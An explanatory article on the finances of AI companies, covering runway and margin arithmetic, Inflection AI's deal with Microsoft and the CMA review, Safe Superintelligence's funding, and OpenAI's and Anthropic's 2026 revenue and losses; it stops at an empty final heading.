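# AI companies without a working revenue model, and what happens to the assistants they abandon

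## How an AI company can raise billions and still run out of money

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Amazon's Alexa, that answers questions or carries out tasks for people who talk or type to it in ordinary language. Some assistants come from startups and laboratories funded mainly by investors, others from large companies that pay for them out of older businesses. They are expensive to build and run, and many have cost more than their users ever paid. Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, had millions of users and still declared bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported that month in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Amazon, by contrast, has kept Alexa through years of losses.

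Explaining that difference takes a few terms from business finance, and some arithmetic no harder than division.

### Money from investors and money from customers

Funding is money investors put into a company in exchange for part of its ownership. Revenue is money customers or advertisers pay for what the company provides, and a revenue model is the company's way of getting them to pay. A company can have a great deal of funding and no revenue, because its investors are paying for a share of profits they expect later. They can refuse to invest again the next time the company tries to raise money.

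Funding announcements tend to mix figures that mean different things. In March 2026 OpenAI announced a $122 billion round that valued the company at $852 billion, when its revenue was about $2 billion a month, according to company statements collected in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026). The $852 billion is what all of OpenAI's shares would be worth at the price the newest investors agreed to pay, not money the company can spend. Peterson points out that this figure can overstate the company's value, because new investors often get protections that other shareholders lack. Even the $122 billion was money investors had committed, not cash OpenAI already held. Some of the investors also sell computing to the companies they fund, so part of the money can return to them as payment.

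The sales figures need care too, because fast-growing AI companies usually publish their annualized revenue, or run rate, which is recent revenue, often one month's, scaled up to a year. A company that took in $10 million last month has annualized revenue of $120 million, but if its sales climbed steadily from nothing over the past twelve months, customers paid it only about $65 million in that time. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue reached $9 billion by the end of 2025, while Peterson puts its revenue for that whole year at nearly $4.6 billion.

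Annualizing recent sales is not dishonest, since a growing company earns more in December than in January, but each company chooses its own method. Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, quoted by the software blogger Willison (2026), reported that Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscriptions. Multiplying by 13 assumes that usage will hold up for a year, but customers who pay by usage can use less next month.

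### Cash burn and runway

Cash burn is the amount by which the cash a company pays out exceeds the cash it takes in over a period. Runway is how long the company can last at that rate without new money. *Cash runway*, a glossary entry from the Business Development Bank of Canada, defines it as the cash balance divided by the burn rate, which is usually monthly.

A hypothetical company has $1 billion, spends $50 million a month and earns $10 million a month. It loses $40 million a month, so its money will last 25 months. Its managers probably have less time than that to act, because raising money takes months and investors can demand better terms from a company that is nearly out of cash.

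The calculation also assumes that next year's burn will be similar to last month's. BDC advises measuring burn over a longer period, since two months of data can mislead. This advice matters even more for an AI company because a single training run can change the figure suddenly. If the invented company spends an extra $200 million on a new model, it loses five months of runway.

Burn is also different from the loss in a company's accounts, which can include costs that use no cash and so don't bring the company closer to running out of money. Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026 came after $2.0 billion of such costs were deducted, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

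### Every answer costs something

Once a firm has written an accounting program, each additional customer costs it almost nothing to serve. Ordinary software companies therefore have high gross margins, typically keeping 60 to 80 percent of revenue after the direct cost of serving customers.

An AI company pays for training, the computing that builds a model, and for inference, the computing that answers each user request. *AI Token Futures Market (2026)* treats training as a one-time fixed cost and inference as a cost that recurs with every use. Companies usually price inference by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law (2026)*, the cost of producing a token depends on processors, memory and energy. That cost falls when the machines handle many requests together and stay busy, so each answer costs more to produce in an underused data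 center.

In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimate that OpenAI had revenue of about $6 billion and inference costs of about $4 billion between August and December 2025, when GPT-5 was its main model. That gives a gross margin of roughly 30 percent, though their figures come from press reports and educated guesses, and they put the plausible range at 25 to 45 percent. According to their notes, 40 to 50 percent of OpenAI's inference spending in 2025 went on people who paid nothing. Every question a free user asks a chatbot adds to the company's costs, whereas a free user of an accounting program costs almost nothing.

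Thin margins are not inevitable, though. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.28 billion and spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve its customers, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

The effect of growth on the invented company's runway depends on its margin. Suppose each new dollar of revenue costs 50 cents to serve in one case and $1.50 in another. In the second case, the gross margin on the new business is minus 50 percent.

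| Monthly revenue | Monthly burn if a new dollar costs $0.50 | Runway | Monthly burn if a new dollar costs $1.50 | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $40 million | 25 months | $40 million | 25 months |
| $20 million | $35 million | 29 months | $45 million | 22 months |
| $50 million | $20 million | 50 months | $60 million | 17 months |
| $90 million | none | no limit | $80 million | 12.5 months |

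Growth rescues the company at 50 cents, but at $1.50 the company runs out of money sooner as its product becomes more popular. The two companies look alike from outside for a while, because both would report the $1.08 billion in annualized revenue at the bottom of the table and could raise money on it.

### Models go out of date

Training a single model is a one-time cost, but a company that wants to keep its customers has to pay to train new models repeatedly, because rivals continue to release better ones.

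*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measured how quickly AI models lose their share of revenue, using weekly sales from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models and can switch between them by making a small change to their code. The typical leading model lost half its share within twelve weeks of its launch period and kept about 4 percent of its original share a year later. Newer models from other companies took about four fifths of what it lost.

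OpenRouter's buyers are the most ready to leave, while large firms that have built a model into their own systems move more slowly. A model that loses share in a fast-growing market can also still earn a steady income. The typical model still on sale after a year earned about as many dollars on OpenRouter as it had at the start. If the wider market grew only as fast as OpenAI's and Anthropic's total revenue, the same loss of share would cut that income by two thirds or more.

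Still, AI companies have little time to earn back the cost of training a model. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a leading model that cost $100 million to $1 billion to train must reach annualized revenue of roughly $300 million to $3 billion within a month of launch to repay that cost. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before it launched GPT-5, but made only about $2 billion of gross profit in the four months before a newer model replaced GPT-5.

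Neither group concludes that building models is a bad investment. Much of what a company learns from one model goes into the next, and Zhang and colleagues find that this accumulated ability loses roughly 40 to 50 percent of its value a year, compared with 96 percent for an individual model. But that ability does very little for a company that can't afford to build the next model.

### Computing ordered years ahead

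An AI developer also has to decide how much computing to buy long before it knows how many customers it will have. It usually signs a compute commitment, a contract for future computing capacity that requires it to pay much of the price even if it doesn't need the capacity. Buying later costs more. Rijo notes that Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss partly on $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than capacity it had booked for several years.

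AI companies' customers seldom sign up on terms as binding as those the companies accept for infrastructure. Reuters reported, as Peterson notes, that about 80 percent of Anthropic's infrastructure obligations either could not be cancelled or had to be paid regardless of use. Kahn writes that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

The invented company might have committed $30 million of its $50 million monthly spending in this way. If half its customers then left, revenue would fall to $5 million a month. Without the contract, managers could halve all their spending to $25 million, burn $20 million a month and last 50 months. With it, they could halve only the other $20 million, so they would spend $40 million, burn $35 million and last 29 months.

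Even if the company closed, it would still owe $30 million a month for its computers. If the contract had five years left, the total would be $1.8 billion, and the company would have $1 billion in the bank. Its managers would have to renegotiate, find someone else to take over the computers, or file for bankruptcy.

### Three ways of being short

People often describe all loss-making AI companies as being in the same trouble. They are in at least three different kinds.

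A company with no product to sell depends entirely on investors and their opinion of it. Without its $10 million of sales, the invented company would last 20 months, and outsiders would learn nothing in that time about whether anyone would pay. That can suit investors who are betting on talented people or a distant discovery.

A company that sells below cost loses money on each customer, however many it has. In *How to think about AI company finances*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) gives the example of MoviePass, a cinema subscription that charged $9.95 a month for up to a film a day and bought the tickets at full price. In the first half of 2018, its subscribers paid $121 million and their tickets cost it $313 million. Unlike MoviePass, an AI company in this position can hope that its costs will fall if it waits, because running a model of a given quality gets cheaper quickly. But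 its users may want the newest model, which costs more to run.

Other companies sell enough to cover today's costs but not what they have promised to pay later. Lee defends many companies that look like this. He imagines a coffee shop that loses money for a year, then makes a profit of $500 a month. Its owner opens two more shops, each of which loses $5,500 in its first month, so the business loses $10,500 that month, more than ever before. Yet every cup sells for twice what the beans cost, and each shop will become profitable in time. Amazon lost money for years in the same way before its first full-year profit in 2003.

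The argument is a good reason not to treat a growing loss as proof of failure, but it doesn't account for spending a company has already committed to. The owner of the coffee chain can stop opening shops whenever sales disappoint, while a company with large compute commitments has, in effect, already signed the leases on shops it will open in 2029. In the table, the invented company breaks even when its sales reach $90 million a month. If it has by then ordered enough new computing to add $50 million to its monthly bill next year, its sales must grow by more than half to break even again, assuming the new machines can serve all the new customers at no further cost. If sales don't grow, it loses $50 million a month, and a billion dollars lasts 20 months.

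### How a product ends

When money runs short or managers lose patience, a company can withdraw a product in several ways. It can shut the product down, as Humane did with its AI Pin, a wearable device that stopped working when its servers went offline. It can move users to a newer product, as Google is doing with Google Assistant and Gemini. It can sell the product to another company, which then decides what happens to the accounts and data. Or it can remove features a few at a time until little is left, as Microsoft did with Cortana.

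Assistants mostly run on the company's machines, so when the company stops paying for those machines, users usually have nothing left to run. Older software installed on a user's own computer, such as a word processor, keeps working after its maker abandons it.

AI companies already retire models routinely. Zhang and colleagues found that a model is served for a median of 16 months. Companies give final notice at around 11 months, when the model has typically fallen to 2.5 percent of its peak share of revenue on OpenRouter, so few paying developers are left to object. In consumer apps, however, the company usually switches users to a new model on the day it comes out. It can do this because it controls the default, the model the app uses unless the user changes it.

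A company with a large installed base, meaning the devices or accounts that already have its product, can put a new assistant in front of millions of people this way without persuading any of them to choose it. It may also be able to cover the assistant's losses with profits from another product, which is called a cross-subsidy. The runway formula is of little use for such an assistant, because the company has plenty of cash and the assistant lasts for as long as the company's managers think it is worth the expense.

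## Inflection AI and the laboratories funded before they had revenue

Inflection AI gave away its assistant, a chatbot named Pi, and had no older business to pay for it. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, started the company in California in early 2022 with the researcher Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. Two years later, after the company had raised about $1.5 billion, Suleyman, Simonyan and most of their colleagues went to work for Microsoft, while Pi remained with Inflection.

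Some of Inflection's investors made a profit even though Microsoft never bought the company. Investors have since put far larger sums into laboratories with even less to sell. One reason the risk can seem bearable is the hope that a large company will always pay for the staff. Inflection is a good test of that hope because its ending is unusually well documented.

### A companion with no price

Pi, short for "personal intelligence", came out in May 2023 and was free. Inflection AI (2023) described it as a kind and supportive companion that could also act as a teacher, coach or confidante. At the end of June the company announced that it had raised $1.3 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia, Hoffman, Bill Gates and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, on top of $225 million from a first round in 2022. The new round valued Inflection at $4 billion, according to an unnamed person quoted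 in BNN Bloomberg's *Inflection AI raises $1.3 billion from Reid Hoffman, Bill Gates and Nvidia*.

Inflection planned to spend much of the money on computing. It was building a cluster of 22,000 Nvidia H100 processors, then among the best chips for training AI models, with Nvidia and with CoreWeave, a company that rents out such machines. Some of Nvidia's investment was therefore likely to come back to Nvidia. DailyAI's *Inflection AI raises $1.3 billion just 2 months after releasing its chatbot* (2023) relayed a Reuters report that the funding was a mix of cash and cloud credit, which a startup can spend only on the computers of the company that grants it. Suleyman said the deal left Inflection "at liberty to do whatever we want on the commercial front".

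It is hard to see how Inflection could have made money from Pi. It could have charged a subscription, but people could already talk to capable chatbots for free. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority later reviewed the company's internal documents for *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) and found that Pi was about as capable as many of its competitors. Its "emotional intelligence", a more human manner of conversation, set it apart. Nobody had an objective way to measure that quality, and rivals could easily copy it if users turned out to want it. Advertising would have been awkward in a chatbot meant for people to confide in.

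That left selling to businesses. Microsoft told the CMA that Inflection's consumer chatbot, Pi, served as a proof of concept, and that business sales were essential to bring in money and keep it going. But the CMA found that the business side was still in its initial stages in early 2024, and that none of the potential customers who had looked at Inflection's model named anything that made it more attractive than established competitors' products.

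A free chatbot can still bring in revenue. OpenAI gave ChatGPT away and then persuaded a minority of its huge number of users to subscribe, but Pi never had that many users. The CMA found that Pi drew a very small share of UK visits to chatbot sites and that Inflection, unlike many of its competitors, had not managed to increase or sustain its user numbers. A companion chatbot is also expensive to give away, because a good one invites long conversations. Inflection therefore had both problems described in the previous section. It had almost nothing to sell, and it lost money on each person who used Pi.

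### How Microsoft took on the staff without buying the company

On March 19, 2024, Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman to run a new division, Microsoft AI, with Simonyan as its chief scientist. Most of Inflection's 70 employees went too. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff*, Microsoft agreed to pay Inflection $620 million for a license to its models and about $30 million for giving up legal rights over the hiring. Reuters also reported a total of about $650 million, in cash. Both relied on an unnamed person familiar with the deal, and the CMA removed the sums from its published decision, so the figure is not official.

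This was a license-and-hire deal, in which a large company licenses a startup's technology and hires its key staff without buying the company. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI later that year. The contracts the CMA examined make it possible to trace how one such deal worked.

Microsoft first made offers to individual Inflection employees, who accepted them and resigned. This step involved no sale, and California generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. If Microsoft had wanted only the people, it could in principle have hired them without paying Inflection.

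But those people knew how Inflection's models worked and would be building similar ones, so Inflection could have sued. Microsoft therefore paid for a license to Inflection's intellectual property. It told the CMA that the license was meant to let its new employees use what they knew without the risk of litigation. The license was non-exclusive, so Inflection could keep using the technology and license it to others. In a separate agreement, Inflection and its shareholders gave up any claims against Microsoft over the recruitment.

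The license fee goes to the company, which then decides how much to pass on to its investors. *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents*, by Hu and Varghese, reports, citing a source, that Inflection used the fee to pay the investment firms Greylock and Dragoneer, along with some others, 1.5 times what they had put in. Not every investor can have received that return, because paying 1.5 times the whole $1.525 billion invested would have taken about $2.3 billion, far more than the $650 million fee. Greylock and Dragoneer had both invested in the first round, which raised only $225 million, and paying 1.5 times that whole round would have taken about $338 million.

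Inflection kept its name, product and technology, but hardly any of the people who made them. Microsoft helped it keep going by increasing an existing line of credit, lifting restrictions on how Inflection could spend it, and assigning some of the staff it had hired from Inflection to provide technical support during a transition. Inflection appointed a new chief executive, Sean White, on the day of the announcement, and a new management team two months later. The company remained responsible for Pi.

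Microsoft said it did not buy Inflection because it already had its own assistant, Copilot, and had no interest in a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark. Bloomberg noted at the time that the deal resembled an "acqui-hire", the purchase of a company for its staff, except that Microsoft did not buy the company, and that it still raised antitrust questions.

### The British decision

The CMA opened its formal investigation in July 2024 and decided the case on September 4. It first had to establish whether there was a merger to review. Under UK law, a merger occurs when two "enterprises" come under common control. An enterprise means all or part of a business's activities, rather than a legal entity. Microsoft argued that it had acquired only "bare assets", as any employer does when it recruits. It said that the employees had chosen individually to leave, that some had gone elsewhere,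 and that Inflection still owned all its products.

The CMA disagreed. It reasoned that AI technology goes out of date quickly, so a model or chatbot keeps its value only while a team with the right expertise keeps developing it. Microsoft had taken almost the whole team, with its know-how and a license to its earlier work, and so had acquired a going concern that could continue working on consumer AI from the first day. Recruiting 70 people who had never worked together would not have achieved this. The CMA concluded that hiring a team can be enough to make a merger, even without the license. Microsoft had also gained access to computing clusters, but the CMA's conclusion did not depend on this.

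The CMA claimed the power to block the deal but let it through. It found no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition in consumer chatbots or in the underlying models. Microsoft's share of UK chatbot visits was above 25 percent only because the CMA counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's, given Microsoft's stake in OpenAI. Pi added between 0 and 5 percentage points, and competitors didn't regard it as much of a threat.

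Inflection's trouble finding users left it without a business and also made its staff easy to hire away, because a regulator is much more likely to object when the product is popular. The CMA asked whether chatbot users would have worse choices after the deal. That is a sensible question for a competition authority, but the answer can be no even if the people who had come to rely on Pi end up worse off.

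### What became of Pi

Inflection turned to business customers, whom it had only begun to seek, and offered them its model, Inflection 2.5, including through Microsoft's cloud service. Pi kept running, but on August 26, 2024, five months after the deal, Inflection announced a cap on the number of messages free users could send, citing strain on its processors while it built up the business side. It also said that users would be able to export their data, which could help them move their conversations to another chatbot.

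Microsoft told the CMA about these changes as further evidence that Pi's future still lay with Inflection. This was legally correct, but Pi's developers were now working on Copilot, and Inflection regarded Pi's free users as a drain on computing capacity it wanted for other uses. Pi was still available when the CMA cleared the deal, with a limit on use and a way for users to leave.

Pi's ending was gentler for its users than a server shutdown would have been, partly because of the credit line and the transition support. But a license-and-hire deal immediately gives the buyer what it wants, whatever happens to the product afterward. Microsoft had said openly that it didn't want Pi's users, and the remaining company had little reason to want them unless they began to pay.

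### Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab

In June 2024, three months after the Microsoft deal, Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory with no chatbot. He had been chief scientist of OpenAI, where he voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and left some months after Altman's return. The new company's one stated goal is to build an AI system that can do everything people can do, without endangering them. Sutskever's co-founders were Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had led AI projects at Apple.

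Safe Superintelligence (SSI) raised $1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion within three months of its founding, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 in *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). Its valuation reached about $30 billion in 2025. When Nvidia announced its own investment in July 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) put the valuation at $32 billion and noted that SSI still had no product or revenue.

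| | Inflection AI | Safe Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $1.525 billion by June 2023 | About $7 billion before Nvidia's investment in July 2026 |
| Valuation | $4 billion | $32 billion |
| Employees | About 70 | More than 50 |
| Product | Pi, free to use | None on sale |

智东西 reports that the $7 billion figure comes from the data firm PitchBook. The figure is uncertain because the company formally announced only the first round, and the rounds that 智东西 lists from before Nvidia's investment total about $3 billion.

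Nvidia and Safe Superintelligence did not disclose the size of the investment, though Bloomberg and the *Financial Times* put it at $5 billion. Safe Superintelligence said the money would let it increase its computing tenfold within a year, because "we reached the point where our research is worth scaling". *前OpenAI首席科学家获英伟达"重仓"，安全超级智能迎来算力飞跃*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that Nvidia decided to invest after a rare look at the laboratory's secret work. That decision is some evidence that the research is promising, because few outsiders are better placed than Nvidia to judge AI research.

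But Nvidia had a second reason to invest. Safe Superintelligence had until then relied mainly on Google's chips, and the deal moved a famous customer to Nvidia's. In *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), the Israeli business newspaper Globes expects Nvidia to recover its money by selling processors. An investor that is also a supplier can profit from a laboratory that never sells anything, so its investment is weaker evidence about the laboratory's prospects than the same sum from a pension fund would be. The same was true of Nvidia's investment in Inflection.

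The expansion also means the money won't last as long. Safe Superintelligence publishes no accounts, but if it had been spending $500 million a year on computing, ten times as much computing would cost $5 billion a year at the same prices. That would use up Nvidia's entire reported investment in a year. With some 50 employees, the laboratory could have survived for a very long time by staying small. Once it scales up, it will probably have to go back to investors or find customers.

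Some of its investors seem to have reached that conclusion already. In late August 2026 Globes reported estimates that several were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides is an investor, said the company meant to launch its first language model within days. Unnamed experts told the newspaper that the model could keep learning after its training had finished, something existing models can't do. If they are right, AI companies might need fewer of the processors sold by Nvidia, which is also an investor. The claims about the model are rumors from people with no stated access to the secretive company, and the report of investor pressure is more solid.

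Gross, one of the founders, left the laboratory in June 2025, and Sutskever then became chief executive and Levy president. Globes reported that Sutskever had declined an offer from Meta to buy the company.

Thinking Machines Lab has moved faster towards something it can sell. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, announced it early in 2025 in a blog post that Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information complained clarified little about what the laboratory would do. Nvidia invested in March 2026, on terms that 卜 describes as similar to those it later agreed with Safe Superintelligence. In July 2026 Thinking Machines released its first model, trained on Nvidia's hardware. Murati's investors could then compare its work with rival models, while Sutskever's investors were still waiting for a model to compare a month later.

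### Nine of fourteen

In February 2024 the financial data company S&P Global listed 14 front-runners in generative AI. Most were developing their own models, and all could raise money easily. Two years later, the company's *Generative AI funding* (2026) found that nine of the 14 had stalled and others had overtaken them.

Three of the ten best-funded startups had lost their staff to a larger company, gone bankrupt, or kept little of their original business. Most of the others had raised no money since or had changed strategy after failing to keep up with the leading model developers. OpenAI and Anthropic, which were already ahead in 2024, later reached valuations in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

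S&P measured success by the change in each company's post-money valuation, which includes the money the newest investors put in. It calls this a crude benchmark and says that stalling is not the same as failing. A post-money valuation changes only when a company raises money, so a startup that covered its costs from customers and never needed another round would look stalled. Safe Superintelligence was not on the list, but it would have looked like one of the great successes, because its valuation rose more than sixfold with no sales. The finding is good evidence that investors changed their minds about most of the early leaders, but much weaker evidence of which ones had built a sound business.

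But a company that lives on investors' money needs their good opinion to survive. The stalled companies ran into trouble during a boom, when investors had plenty of money for their rivals. AI companies raised more than $200 billion in 2025, about half of all technology funding, and newer companies such as xAI and the search startup Perplexity passed many of the older ones.

### Why investors pay anyway

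In her article about the two laboratories, Palazzolo asked why investors kept funding new model makers with no product. OpenAI and others were moving into applications, and cheap models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and others were threatening the profits of anyone who sold models to developers. She concluded that investors must be weighing something other than revenue forecasts.

Investors may have funded these laboratories out of habit. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research organization critical of the industry, points out that OpenAI itself had practically no business model at the end of the 2010s, as Altman told an interviewer. After a decade of very low interest rates, investors had grown used to backing the promise of scale over a sound business plan. Low rates can't be the whole explanation, because the US central bank's main rate was above 5 percent when Inflection raised its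 $1.3 billion. OpenAI is also an awkward example for critics, since its revenue later reached about $2 billion a month.

That history is central to the investors' case, which is mostly arithmetic. If success means reaching OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion and failure means losing everything, an investor who bought into Inflection at $4 billion needed about a one in 200 chance of success to break even on average. At Safe Superintelligence's $32 billion valuation, the chance has to be nearly one in 25. If later funding rounds halve the investor's share, it has to be about one in 13.

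Two of S&P's 14 did get that big, a better rate than one in 13, but those two were already the leaders when S&P drew up its list, and they had customers. A laboratory that starts now also has to catch up with them. One in 200 looks like a reasonable bet on a team as accomplished as Inflection's, even though the bet lost. Betting on one in 13 requires the much more specific belief that Sutskever knows something about building AI that far larger companies haven't found out.

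Investors respond that failure doesn't mean losing everything. Researchers who can build a leading model are scarce, and large companies will pay a great deal for a team of them, so even a failed laboratory keeps some value. Inflection's early investors, for example, reportedly got back 1.5 times their money in about two years, or some 22 percent a year, even though the company's product had failed to catch on.

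The deal also shows how little investors could count on getting back. Microsoft's $650 million came to 43 percent of what Inflection had raised. That was enough to repay the first $225 million with a profit, but not enough by itself to repay the $1.3 billion raised later. Investors in Safe Superintelligence are mostly in the same position as Inflection's later investors. Microsoft paid about $9.3 million for each Inflection employee. At that rate, a team of 50 would bring roughly $465 million, but a buyer would have to pay about $140 million per employee to return $7 billion.

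The comparison is rough, and probably unfair to Sutskever, whose reputation alone may be worth more than most teams. Meta's reported offer suggests that at least one buyer thought so. But buyers make such offers while the research still looks promising. If Safe Superintelligence's first model disappoints, the price of its team will fall just when investors are relying on it.

Another problem with relying on scarce people is that investors don't own them. Microsoft paid Inflection's investors because it wanted a license, a promise not to sue, and nearly the whole team at once. Investors may get nothing when a founder leaves alone. When Gross left Safe Superintelligence, its investors kept their shares in a company he no longer worked for.

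## OpenAI and Anthropic: revenue set against computing commitments

OpenAI and Anthropic have the paying customers that Inflection and Safe Superintelligence lacked, and together took in about $27 billion from them in the third quarter of 2026. Their weak point is cost. OpenAI still spends about two dollars for each dollar it earns. Anthropic roughly breaks even, but it has promised to pay some $900 billion over the next two decades, mostly for computing, without knowing how many customers it will have.

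Much more is public about Anthropic than about OpenAI, because Anthropic sold shares on the stock market in November 2026. This required it to file a prospectus, Form S-1, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and it updated the figures in several amendments. OpenAI is still private, and its figures come from journalists who have seen its documents or talked to people familiar with those documents.

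### OpenAI's loss grew while its ratio improved

OpenAI took in $13 billion in 2025, beating its $10 billion target, and spent $34 billion. About $19 billion went to research and development, more than the company's total revenue, and close to $6 billion went to sales and marketing, according to *Financial Times* figures in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026).

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost 50 percent more than in the second. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, according to documents seen by *The Wall Street Journal* and described in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). An operating loss is the amount by which the cost of running a business exceeds its revenue, and the adjusted figure leaves out some of those costs.

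| OpenAI | Revenue | Spending | Loss | Spent per dollar earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, whole year | $13 billion | $34 billion | $21 billion | $2.62 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | $16.8 billion | $10.1 billion | $2.50 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $20.9 billion | $10.9 billion | $2.09 |

The ratio in the last column improves while the loss grows. Between the second and third quarters, revenue rose by $3.3 billion and spending by about $4.1 billion, or about $1.24 for each extra dollar of revenue. This lowered OpenAI's average spending per dollar of revenue, which had been $2.50, but increased the loss because spending rose more than revenue. OpenAI could keep improving its ratio for years without making a profit. Its loss will shrink only when each extra dollar of revenue adds less than a dollar of cost.

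Some of the improvement since 2025 may come from a difference in accounting. Stan does not describe the 2025 total as adjusted, so it may include costs that the 2026 figures leave out. The second and third quarters are on the same basis, so comparing them is safer.

OpenAI also told investors that it ended September with roughly $50 billion in annualized revenue. That is about $4.2 billion a month, compared with an average of $3.3 billion over the quarter, so sales were probably still climbing fast when the quarter ended. Bloomberg, as cited by Dina, attributes the growth to new models, aggressive price cuts and a bigger push into AI agents.

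This figure is hard to compare with Anthropic's because the two companies count sales through partners differently. Anthropic includes sales made through the cloud companies that resell its models, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for access to a model and the cloud company keeps $20, one method gives revenue of $100 and a cost of $20, and the other gives revenue of $80, but the profit is the same. The difference in method therefore explains part of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue lead of $17 billion to $10 billion, but not the difference in the companies' losses.

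If OpenAI had received all $122 billion of its March funding round by April, and its losses used up cash dollar for dollar, two quarters would have taken $21 billion and the remaining $101 billion would last about nine more quarters, until the end of 2028. The money could run out earlier, because investors had committed it without necessarily handing it over, or later, because OpenAI had other cash and some of its costs may not use cash. But a company that loses this much will have to return to investors well before it runs out, and in June Stan described OpenAI as preparing a stock market listing at a valuation of $1 trillion.

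### Anthropic's $80 billion loss and its positive cash flow

Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025, then $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third, according to figures compiled by the research firm Sacra. Quarterly growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. The blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals', citing users' dislike of several versions of Opus and the impressive quality of OpenAI's Astra.

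Anthropic's filing reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but an operating loss of only $693 million. Almost all of the difference came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's shares became more valuable, so did the right to receive them, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss even though no money left the company.

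The charge does matter to the other shareholders, because the lenders will end up with shares worth far more than the money they lent. But it doesn't affect whether Anthropic can pay its bills. Mowshowitz considers the notes effectively converted already, in which case Anthropic won't have to repay them in cash either.

Cash flow is a better guide to that. According to Sacra, Anthropic's operations generated a net $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, after using $2 billion in the same months of 2025. Mowshowitz notes that the company had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion.

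The $2.0 billion of non-cash costs in Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss came from a program that matches employees' donations. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, excluding those costs and stock-based pay, Anthropic's adjusted profit margin was 15 percent, down from 19 percent in the second quarter. On the adjusted figures, each extra dollar of revenue between the two quarters came with a little over 90 cents of extra cost. The equivalent figure for OpenAI was $1.24, although the two companies may exclude different costs.

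### Two dollars for every computing dollar

Anthropic's supporters and critics can both quote the filing accurately and reach very different margins. Stephanie Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* uses the most flattering one, which few software companies exceed. That margin counts only the $2.4 billion Anthropic spent on serving customers against its revenue in the first half of 2026.

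But that leaves out the computing Anthropic uses to develop new models. Kahn reports that the company also compares revenue with all its spending on computing, and says it earns more than two dollars for each dollar spent on computing infrastructure.

His other figures don't seem to support that. He gives $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure in the first half. Adding the $2.4 billion for serving customers brings the total to $12.1 billion, and revenue of $16.28 billion is only 1.35 times that total.

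The $9.7 billion probably explains the discrepancy. Sacra puts all of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and $9.9 billion for the third quarter, which leaves about $8.9 billion for the first half. Research computing can't have cost more than all computing, so the $9.7 billion most likely includes other research costs, such as salaries. Dividing revenue by $8.9 billion gives a ratio of 1.82 for the half-year.

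| Anthropic, 2026 | Revenue | All computing | Revenue per computing dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

The statement was true of the second quarter, the latest one in the accounts Anthropic filed in October, but not of the first or third. *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), from the investment newsletter AdValorem, gives the same result as a margin, with 52 percent of Anthropic's revenue left after paying for all its computing in the second quarter and 42 percent in the third.

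The 85 percent and 42 percent margins can therefore both be right. Anthropic makes a large profit on each answer it sells and spends most of that profit on the next model. This is a far better position than MoviePass was in, but it works only while customers keep buying the next model.

### $900 billion of computing

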